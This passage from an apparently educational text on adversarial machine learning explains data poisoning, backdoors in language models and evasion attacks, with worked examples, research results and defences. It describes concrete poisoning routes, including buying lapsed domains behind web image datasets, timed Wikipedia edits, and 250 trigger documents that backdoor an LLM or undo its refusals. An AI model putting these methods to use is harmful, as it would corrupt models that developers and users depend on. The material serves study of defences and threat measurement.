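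## Recognising poisoning and measuring the damage

Poisoning continues to affect a model after the attacker has gone. To recognise it, an analyst has to work out what the attacker tampered with and which of the model's outputs changed as a result.

### Subtypes of poisoning

In availability poisoning, the attacker wants to make a model so much worse on all kinds of input that it is no longer worth using. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants to change the output only for a few chosen inputs or one narrow group of them.

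The terms "clean-label poisoning" and "model poisoning" describe the attacker's method. Attackers use clean-label poisoning when they cannot choose the labels. If they can choose them, they may attach wrong ones, which is called label flipping. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters instead of the data, for instance by tampering with a model that other people will download or by sending corrupt updates to the server in federated learning.

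One attack can therefore have two of these names, like the ransomware group's targeted, clean-label poisoning in the earlier example.

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) point out in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, that NIST's taxonomy gives model poisoning three different identifiers. They sort poisoning attacks by technique alone, into data poisoning and model poisoning. This is easier to apply, but it is worth recording the attacker's goal as well, because the label "data poisoning" does not indicate whether to expect a general collapse in performance or a few strange errors.

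### Two nested problems

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, express availability poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker solves the outer problem:

choose δ from Δ to maximise L(V, M, θ*)

The defender, without knowing it, solves the inner one by training the model:

θ* = the θ that minimises ℒ(D ∪ D_p(δ), M, θ)

The terms have these meanings:

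- D is the clean training data, and D_p(δ) is the attacker's contribution. The symbol ∪ means that the defender trains on both together.
- δ is the set of changes the attacker makes to the contributed examples, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker could get away with.
- M is the type of model, θ stands for its parameters, and θ* is the particular set of parameters that training produces.
- ℒ is the training loss, the error that the learning algorithm tries to reduce.
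- V is a set of clean examples kept out of training, and L is the model's error on them. This is the defender's own measure of quality.

The attacker chooses the data so that a model trained on it in good faith performs as badly as possible on the defender's metric.

A very simple detector shows how this works. It gives every file a score and puts its threshold midway between the average score of the benign training files, which is 2, and the average of the malicious ones, which is 8. The threshold is therefore 5, and the detector flags anything above it. The benign training set consists of ninety files that all score 2. An attacker now adds ten files that score 20, labelled benign. The benign average becomes

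(90 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 100 = 3.8

and the threshold moves to (3.8 + 8) / 2 = 5.9. A malicious file that scores 5.5, which the detector would have caught before, now passes.

The inner problem here is to calculate two averages, and the outer problem is to choose where to put the ten files. Each extra point on the ten files' scores raises the threshold by 0.05, so the attacker wants those scores as high as Δ allows. If the defender discards any training file that scores above 10, the threshold can reach only 5.4, and the detector still catches the file that scores 5.5.

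The example also shows how an ordinary test can miss poisoning. If all the benign test files score about 2 and all the malicious ones about 8, the detector classifies every file correctly with either threshold. Only a test with malicious files that score between 5 and 5.9 would reveal the change.

Real models are much harder to poison optimally, because the attacker has to predict how training will respond to every possible change. Even choosing the best labels to flip is computationally intractable in general, so attackers rely on approximations. Cinà and colleagues found that availability attacks on deep neural networks had typically assumed the attacker controlled a large share of the training data. They considered it an open question whether such attacks could seriously damage these networks in practice.

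For targeted poisoning the outer problem changes to

choose δ from Δ to minimise L(V, M, θ*) + L(V_t, M, θ*)

where V_t contains the targeted inputs, paired with the wrong labels that the attacker wants. The second term measures how far the attack is from succeeding. The first is the same error on clean examples as before, but the attacker now wants it to be low. A good targeted attack keeps the defender's test results healthy by design.

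### Which figures move

The malware detector from the first section examines 1,000,000 files a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. Suppose availability poisoning raises its false positive rate from 0.1% to 5%. Or suppose targeted poisoning makes it miss one family of ransomware that it used to catch every time and that accounts for five files a day.

| | Before | After availability poisoning | After targeted poisoning |
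|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 990 | 990 | 985 |
| False alarms | 999 | 49,950 | 999 |
| Detection rate | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Precision | 49.8% | 1.9% | 49.6% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 95.00% | 99.90% |

The availability attack would be obvious because the security team would face almost 50,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in fifty would be real. Accuracy would still be 95%, which is another reason not to rely on that measure.

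The targeted attack barely shows in the total number of files caught. If the detector misses files independently of one another, chance alone moves that total by about three a day, so a drop of five would not stand out. But the detection rate for the ransomware family has fallen from 100% to zero. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. Analysts who suspect it should calculate the detection rate separately for each malware family, customer or type of input that someone might have reason to target, though this works only if they guess the right grouping.

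A fall in performance may come from a change in traffic rather than from poisoning. A more direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data and compare the two versions on the same trusted examples. Those examples have to come from a source the attacker could not reach, because tampered examples would distort the comparison.

### The SpamBayes experiments

The classic demonstration is *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), in which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate mail and "unsure". They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on the mail it receives, and that the attacker can write the body of an email but not choose its label. The attacker's messages are spam, and the filter always learns from them as spam. By NIST's later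 definition, this is clean-label poisoning.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam):

score(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers that contain the word w. The filter adjusts the score slightly for rare words and then combines the most informative scores in a message.

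In the "dictionary attack", each of the attacker's messages contains tens of thousands of words that also occur in ordinary mail. In a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in 10 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones has a spam score of 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the word, its score is 0.52, and it no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. Most words occur in only a small fraction of messages, so a hundred extra appearances can outweigh all the filter's earlier data on them.

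The researchers used a public collection of 92,189 emails and training sets of up to 10,000. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, a version of the attack that used vocabulary from online newsgroups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would have switched it off.

The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, as the researchers acknowledge, because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined, so a defender who measured the volume of text would have noticed the attack at once.

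A second attack, the "focused attack", aimed to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sent spam containing words that the bid was likely to include. With 300 attack messages and only 30% of the words guessed correctly, the attack changed the filter's classification of 60% of the 20 emails tested. Nelson and colleagues call this a targeted availability attack because the victim loses legitimate mail. Cinà and colleagues would count targeted poisoning as an attack on integrity, so the two papers could classify the same incident differently.

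### Poisoning data from the web

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to get poisoned data into the huge datasets used to train image generators and language models. It had been less obvious how an attacker could do this than how one could poison a spam filter, which is easy to reach by sending email.

Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the addresses are on domains that have expired. Anyone who buys one of these domains controls what later users download from it, even though the list has not changed. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images.

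To test whether changing so little data could matter, the researchers trained an image model on a private copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the total. They left the captions unchanged because a real attacker could not have changed them. The model misclassified the targeted image in 60% of attempts.

The other method exploits the fixed schedule on which Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages for reuse. A malicious edit made shortly before a page is copied can end up in the permanent copy, even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. The estimate ignores the limits and bans that mass editing would trigger, so it indicates that the copies are vulnerable but does not predict how many articles a real attack would reach.

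The researchers did not poison any public dataset. They looked for signs that anyone else had bought domains for this purpose and found none. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted the protection they recommended, so the $60 figure applies to 2023 and may no longer hold.

### Why the number of documents matters

Researchers usually describe the strength of a poisoning attack by the percentage of the training data that the attacker must poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a percentage is the right measure.

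The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally learned from more text, as they would in practice. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

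The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for the largest model, and this more than 20-fold drop had little effect on the result.

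This suggests that attacks are easier than earlier work implied. That work assumed an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. At that rate, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 155,000 documents of the same length, which would take a large effort to write and publish, whereas one person could write 250. As developers collect more text, an attacker needs about the same number of documents but has more places to plant them. A developer who is told that at most 0.01% of a dataset is suspect should therefore ask how many documents that is before being reassured.

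The result is consistent with the theorem by Kearns and Li in the previous section. That theorem does depend on the attacker's share of the data, but it is about a model's overall error rate, which a backdoor barely affects. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

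The gibberish experiment leaves several questions open. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, but a trigger that only produces nonsense does little harm. More complicated behaviour, such as writing subtly insecure code, might take many more poisoned documents. The researchers also did not put these models through the later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, which might weaken the backdoor. In a separate experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly reduced the effect. The largest current models have far more than 13 billion parameters, so the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at their scale is a plausible extrapolation.

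*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses one of these gaps by examining whether poison in the original training text can survive every later stage of training and make an agent take a harmful action. According to the paper, earlier studies of this kind of poisoning had tested only what chatbots write.

### When clean data makes poison stronger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data makes a poisoning attack succeed. This is unexpected even if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, because adding clean data should then at worst have no effect.

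In their main experiment, a language model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, and it never answered in German. But when they added 100,000 similar lists, written for other or unnamed users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

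An image classifier behaved in much the same way. The poison was 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the label "7". After training on these, the classifier mistook 9.8% of other digits with the patch for a 7. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised that share to 60.5%.

The proposed explanation is about ambiguity. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Training tends to credit the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and this has no visible effect when Michael later asks for a story. Clean lists show that the task does not go with German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, on a scale from 0 to 1:

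L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists assigning credit to the task and the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can never exceed about 0.06 however much clean data there is, which fits the finding that an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

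The formula is a rough guide to the mechanism and does not explain why one of the two language models learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data. The language experiments involved only small models and fine-tuning, and the researchers built the poison themselves. Other studies have found that clean data weakens poison or makes no difference, so these results do not show that dilution is generally dangerous.

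But the result does undermine a natural way of checking a new dataset, which is to train a small test model on it and look for problems. The 5,000 lists would have passed that check. The result also complicates the test of retraining without the suspect data. Removing the 100,000 clean lists would have made the German disappear, so an analyst might have blamed the wrong supplier.

Poison can also be split between stages of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack on two stages, the first using example answers and the second a model trained to score answers. In one such setup, poisoning either stage alone achieved little, but poisoning both produced a working backdoor. If separate teams had each checked their own data, both might have found nothing alarming.

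### Defences and what they miss

Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. Nelson and colleagues tested a method called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on other mail, and discards the message if including it worsens performance too much. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary-attack message without rejecting any ordinary spam. It failed against the focused attack because those messages affected the filtering of only one future email, which was not in the mail used for the comparison.

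Other methods look for examples that differ from the rest. They work best when there are many poisoned examples, so an attacker can use fewer and accept a weaker attack to make detection less likely. Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring pattern in the data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting the training text for language models instead of trying to pick out the bad parts. This could remove an odd trigger phrase, but a faithful rewrite would presumably preserve a false claim.

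Robust training limits the influence of poison that gets into the training set. In the threshold example, the defender could use the median benign score instead of the average. The median stays at 2 after the attacker adds ten files at 20, so the threshold stays at 5. The drawback is that ten honest files of an unusual new kind wouldn't move the threshold either.

A more elaborate version splits the training data into, say, 100 separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Ten poisoned examples can affect at most ten models, so they cannot overturn a vote of 80 to 20. Such guarantees are rare in machine learning. But 250 poisoned examples could reach every model, and each model learns from only a hundredth of the data. Most developers also cannot train a large language model 100 times.

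Provenance checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. For web datasets, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, so that users can discard any image that no longer matches. This stops the attack through lapsed domains, but it also discards many harmless images. Of 2.9 million images still online from one 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, and most of the rest had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying pages in random order or waiting for volunteers to review recent edits, though reviewers would catch crude vandalism more reliably than subtle changes.

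A fingerprint also cannot help if the data was already bad when first recorded, or if the attacker supplied it through the normal channels. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day because it had learned offensive language from the people talking to it. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's filter. In both cases the data was authentic and came from the expected source. Systems that keep learning from the public are especially exposed. Holding new data for review before training would at least give defenders time to inspect it.

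None of these checks on data will find model poisoning, because the data may be clean. Someone who downloads a model can verify that it is the file the supplier published, but not that the supplier trained it honestly. In federated learning, the server can reject updates that look unlike the others, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, a determined attacker can get round this by making malicious updates resemble normal ones. The server can also limit how much any participant can change the model, though they say this usually reduces accuracy somewhat and gives only partial protection.

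## Recognising evasion and measuring the damage

Evasion leaves the model unchanged, so an analyst may find no trace of the attack in the model, and the evidence is in the inputs. The analyst measures the damage by estimating how often an attacker can succeed while changing an input by no more than a stated amount.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a trained model err, usually so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who wrote the search for one as an optimisation problem:

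minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

Here x is the original image, r is the change, ‖r‖ is the size of the change, f is the classifier and l is the wrong label the attacker wants. The altered pixels must also stay within the valid range for an image. An exact solution is hard to compute, but approximations worked for every network and every sample the researchers tried. In one set of examples, an image classifier labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich", including one of a school bus.

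Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, put the problem the other way round. Their detector gives each sample a score g(x) and flags it as malicious unless the score is below zero. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and tries to

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d measures distance and d_max is the most change the attacker can afford. Szegedy and colleagues' version finds the nearest mistake, while this one finds the most confident mistake within a budget. Biggio and colleagues preferred it because a sample that only just crosses the threshold is a poor attack, which the defender can stop by moving the threshold slightly. It also suits measurement better, since every input either survives a given budget or doesn't.

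The two groups worked independently, but evasion was already known. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), research from 2004 had shown that a few well-chosen changes to an email could fool simple spam filters. The 2013 work extended such attacks to neural networks, which many people had expected to be harder to fool.

### Distance limits and targets

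Researchers mostly use three measures of distance. The ℓ0 distance counts how many features have changed, ℓ2 is straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single feature. Image pixels usually have brightness values from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value change at the same time by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

Biggio and colleagues say the measure should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. For spam, that might be the number of words the spammer can alter before the message loses its meaning. For malware, the limits are more awkward because the altered program still has to run.

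Real attackers may ignore such limits. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of someone else. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape when Developing and Deploying AI Systems*, doubt that practical attacks on AI systems rely much on gradients, the mathematical tool behind most published methods. An analyst should therefore not rule out evasion because a change is crude or obvious. A mask alters the input, and it counts as evasion if the system then accepts the wearer as someone else.

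In a targeted evasion attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong output, while in an untargeted attack any wrong output will do. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that can make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for a chosen person (targeted) or simply fail to recognise the wearer (untargeted). In poisoning, "targeted" instead means that the attack affects only a few chosen inputs. For a detector with two possible outputs, targeted and untargeted evasion are the same. With many outputs, untargeted attacks are easier, so their success rates are not comparable with those of targeted attacks.

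### How small changes add up

A linear model shows most clearly why tiny changes can matter. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The gradient describes how the score responds to a small change in each feature, and for a linear model it is simply the list of weights. Suppose there are 1,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may move each feature by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. By lowering the features with positive weights and raising those with negative weights, the attacker can shift the score by

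1,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.5

No feature changes visibly or contributes more than 0.0005 to the shift in the score, but a malicious file that scored 0.4 above the threshold now passes.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. The typical shift would be 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016, roughly a thirtieth of what the attacker achieves. Random noise is therefore a poor test of how well a model resists evasion. Szegedy and colleagues found the same in neural networks that read handwritten digits. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced one network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about 16 times as strong made digits hardly readable to people, yet 51% of the classifications were still correct.

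Researchers agree less on why neural networks, which are not linear, have this weakness. Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as rare "pockets" among the possible inputs, and many researchers blamed the networks' complexity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that linear classifiers have the same problem. They proposed instead that modern networks behave almost linearly in a space with many dimensions, so small changes add up as described above. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) calls this the linearity hypothesis.

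A newer explanation is that a network accepts a huge number of inputs as, say, a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied small images of 3,072 numbers each. Natural pictures of any one category varied in only about 20 independent ways, but the images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that category varied in about 3,060. Such a set fills nearly the whole space of possible images, so every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network would confidently call a cat. Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets were more robust, as the theory predicts. This correlation doesn't show that shrinking the sets would fix the problem. The explanations are compatible, so more than one may be right.

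### Gradients, queries and transfer

An attacker who knows a neural network's parameters can compute its gradient for any input. The fast gradient sign method uses this gradient once, moving every feature by the full permitted amount in the harmful direction, as in the linear example. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. PGD is usually the stronger attack because a network's gradient changes as the input moves.

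An attacker who doesn't have a model's parameters can still attack it by sending queries. Score-based attacks estimate the gradient from small changes in the model's confidence scores. Decision-based attacks need only the final label and search along the boundary between two categories. Vassilev and colleagues say that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Hiding the confidence scores therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

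In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it and tries them on the target. This can reduce the number of queries to the target, sometimes to none. Biggio and colleagues considered an attacker who knows the type of classifier and the features it uses, and collects similar data to train a substitute. An attacker who labels that data by querying the target also begins to copy the model.

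Adversarial examples transfer between networks at widely varying rates. In Szegedy and colleagues' digit experiments, examples made for one network fooled a smaller one 20.3% of the time, but only 6.6% of those made for the smaller network fooled the larger. Somewhat stronger random noise caused no errors in either. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate data. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reports less transfer between networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, than earlier work found on digits. Keeping a model secret may help, but an attacker who finds a good substitute could still evade it.

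Transfer can also help an analyst distinguish evasion from a backdoor. Some adversarial changes are "universal", meaning that the same small pattern causes errors when added to most images, so they look very much like backdoor triggers. But Vassilev and colleagues note that universal changes tend to work across different network designs. A trigger works because of what one particular model learned, so if the pattern also fools a model trained separately on trusted data, evasion is the likelier explanation, though a failure to transfer would prove little.

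### What accuracy hides

Suppose attackers learn to disguise their files from a malware detector that examines 1,000,000 files a day, and its detection rate falls from 99% to 60%.

| | Before | Under evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 990 | 600 |
| Malicious files missed | 10 | 400 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| Detection rate | 99.0% | 60.0% |
| Precision | 49.8% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.90% | 99.86% |

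Forty times as much malware gets through, but accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

The defender wouldn't know most of the figures in this table at the time, because a missed file goes unnoticed until it causes trouble. They would see alarms drop from 1,989 to 1,599 a day, which might look like a quiet week. Rerunning the ordinary test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because it contains no disguised files and the detector would score as well as before. It is more useful to keep malicious files that are later found by other means, undo the suspected disguise where possible, and check whether the detector then flags them.

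Evaluating a model before an attack requires a separate measure of its performance under attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and that no permitted change can make it misclassify. Nobody can try every permitted change, so evaluators run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. One of their ordinary networks classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

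For a malware detector, the equivalent measure is the detection rate on malicious files that an attacker may alter, together with the usual false positive rate. Including harmless files in the detection rate would again hide the damage.

A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and perturbation limit used to measure it. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one type of network with a standard defence has a robust accuracy of 46.95% at a limit of 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests models with several distance measures, on the grounds that using only one can hide a model's worst failures.

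### Results on standard benchmarks

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as "horse" and "truck". The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, lists these leading results:

| Images | ℓ∞ limit | Top defended model, unaltered images | Same model under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered images |
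|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The top model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 93.6% of pictures correctly without any attack and 75.3% under AutoAttack. The 98 defended models on the leaderboard average only 53.44% under attack. Bunzel counted these models in July 2026, but the newest dates from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues came close to the top model with a rival approach in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which scored 95.76% on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 74.97% under attack.

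A perfect score may be impossible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained many models of different sizes and estimated that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best model. Some images had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a model that correctly classified the altered image would be marked wrong. The gap between 75% and human performance is therefore about 15 points, not 25. But the researchers estimated that closing it with existing methods would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

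### Three defences

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify adversarial examples correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues write it as

choose θ to minimise the average of [ the maximum of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over permitted changes δ ]

where y is the correct label for x and L is the error. As with poisoning, one problem sits inside another, but the roles have swapped. The attacker now solves the inner problem by finding the worst change to each example, and the developer solves the outer one by choosing parameters that cope with it.

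Most models on the leaderboard use adversarial training, which doesn't guarantee robustness. The developer knows only that the attacks used so far have failed on a certain share of inputs. The method also takes a lot of computation. With the usual ten-step attack, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as normal, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images.

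Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that holds against every attack within its limit. The system makes many copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the most common output. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning category would come up with probability at least p, no change with an ℓ2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. The system has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee itself holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%.

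An ℓ2 guarantee isn't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ limits in the table. Moving all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, well outside a radius of 0.64. Smoothing also requires many runs of the model for each input, and the noise reduces accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues add that smoothing typically certifies only some of the test inputs.

Formal verification proves mathematically that no permitted change to a given input can alter the model's output. The proof is simple for the linear detector. Permitted changes can shift its score by at most 0.5, so they cannot hide a malicious file that scores 0.6 above the threshold. In a neural network, the effect of each feature depends on the others, so a verifier has to account for a vast number of combinations. Researchers have extended verification from small networks to larger ones, but Vassilev and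 colleagues still list poor scaling, heavy computing requirements and restrictions on the operations a network may use as its main limitations.

Both kinds of proof show that the output stays the same, but that output may have been wrong to begin with. They also apply only within the stated distance, so a proof for changes of up to 8/255 doesn't cover a person wearing a mask.

### Adaptive evaluation

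Many published defences were much weaker than they first looked. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that got past 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 defences. The original evaluations had often used standard attacks, even though the defended model no longer met the assumptions behind them. An evaluator designs an adaptive attack with full knowledge of the defence, as a determined attacker might.

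The most common failure is gradient masking, where a defence flattens the model's gradient so that PGD gets stuck, even though the adversarial examples still exist. It is like walking downhill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot, then reaching a flat terrace with a cliff a metre away and not knowing which way to go. An attacker can get around the masking by approximating the missing gradient, querying the model or transferring examples from another model.

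Masking can also happen by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-processing models whose confidence was so high that rounding in the computer's arithmetic reduced some gradients to exactly zero. The attacks then failed, which made the models look robust. Changing the formula that the attack maximised solved the problem.

An attack that ignores gradients should normally do worse than one that uses them, and if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) applies this check to a range of models and finds masking in one type. Robust accuracy should also never rise when the limit on the attacker's changes is loosened, because the attacker can still make every change it could before. A 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises,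 also calls for several different kinds of attack and for evidence that each has run long enough.

AutoAttack automates part of this. It combines three gradient attacks with one that uses only queries, and its settings are fixed, so a researcher cannot weaken it by accident. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that the scores of many existing defences fell significantly when AutoAttack's creators tested them. But a fixed set of attacks can't adapt to a new defence. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) proposes a defence whose internal state can jump when the input changes slightly, and warns that a naive test of it would give a false sense of security. Wang therefore also attacks it through several substitute models.

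The leaderboard may need the same caution. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) produced the table's top three models by adding a component to models that others had already trained. The component replaces any internal value close to its average with the average itself. Its gradient there is zero, and a flat region of this kind can stall an attack. They reported improvements from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) lists the same ImageNet model at 58.92%, below the figure reported without the component. Leads of one or two points are best treated as provisional until someone has tried hard to break the defence.

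### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Defended models are nearly always less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for an ordinary model of the same design. For exact matches alone, the average gaps ranged from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Only two defended models were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

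Vassilev and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, and a theoretical argument supports this view. Suppose a detector can use one feature that attackers cannot alter, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a thousand weak features that they can alter. If it uses all of them, it is 99% accurate on ordinary files but fails badly under attack. If it uses only the first feature, it is 90% accurate in both cases. No training method can avoid this choice, because it comes from the data.

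The argument proves that such a conflict can exist, but not that photographs or program files contain one as large as the gaps Bunzel measured. People classify pictures accurately and are much harder to fool than models, so far better combinations of accuracy and robustness must be possible, at least for images. Some researchers attribute the conflict to the definition of robustness, which requires a model to keep its original answer even when altering the input has changed the correct answer. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, some altered pictures also misled people, which lends this view some support.

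Recent results also suggest that part of the gap comes from current methods. Wu and colleagues used a larger network and trained it for longer, which raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 94.35% to 95.76% and robust accuracy from 71.31% to 74.97%. Improving one therefore does not always mean lowering the other. This result does not show that the gap can close completely, and the gap remains very large on CIFAR-100.

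A company choosing a detector today faces the trade-off whether or not it is inherent. Suppose its present detector catches 99% of ordinary malware and 60% of disguised malware, while a hardened version catches 95% and 85%, with the same rate of false alarms. The hardened version catches more malware overall only if attackers disguise more than about 14% of their files. The company can measure the four detection rates in advance, but it must estimate what share of files attackers will disguise.

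## Recognising attempts to copy a model

Hardening a detector against evasion does little to stop a customer from copying it. Model extraction can consist entirely of ordinary queries and answers. It leaves the model's accuracy, detection rate and false positive rate unchanged, so the measures that reveal poisoning and evasion do not detect it. The owner loses the model's confidentiality and, as a result, some of the money it could have earned.

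### What counts as a copy

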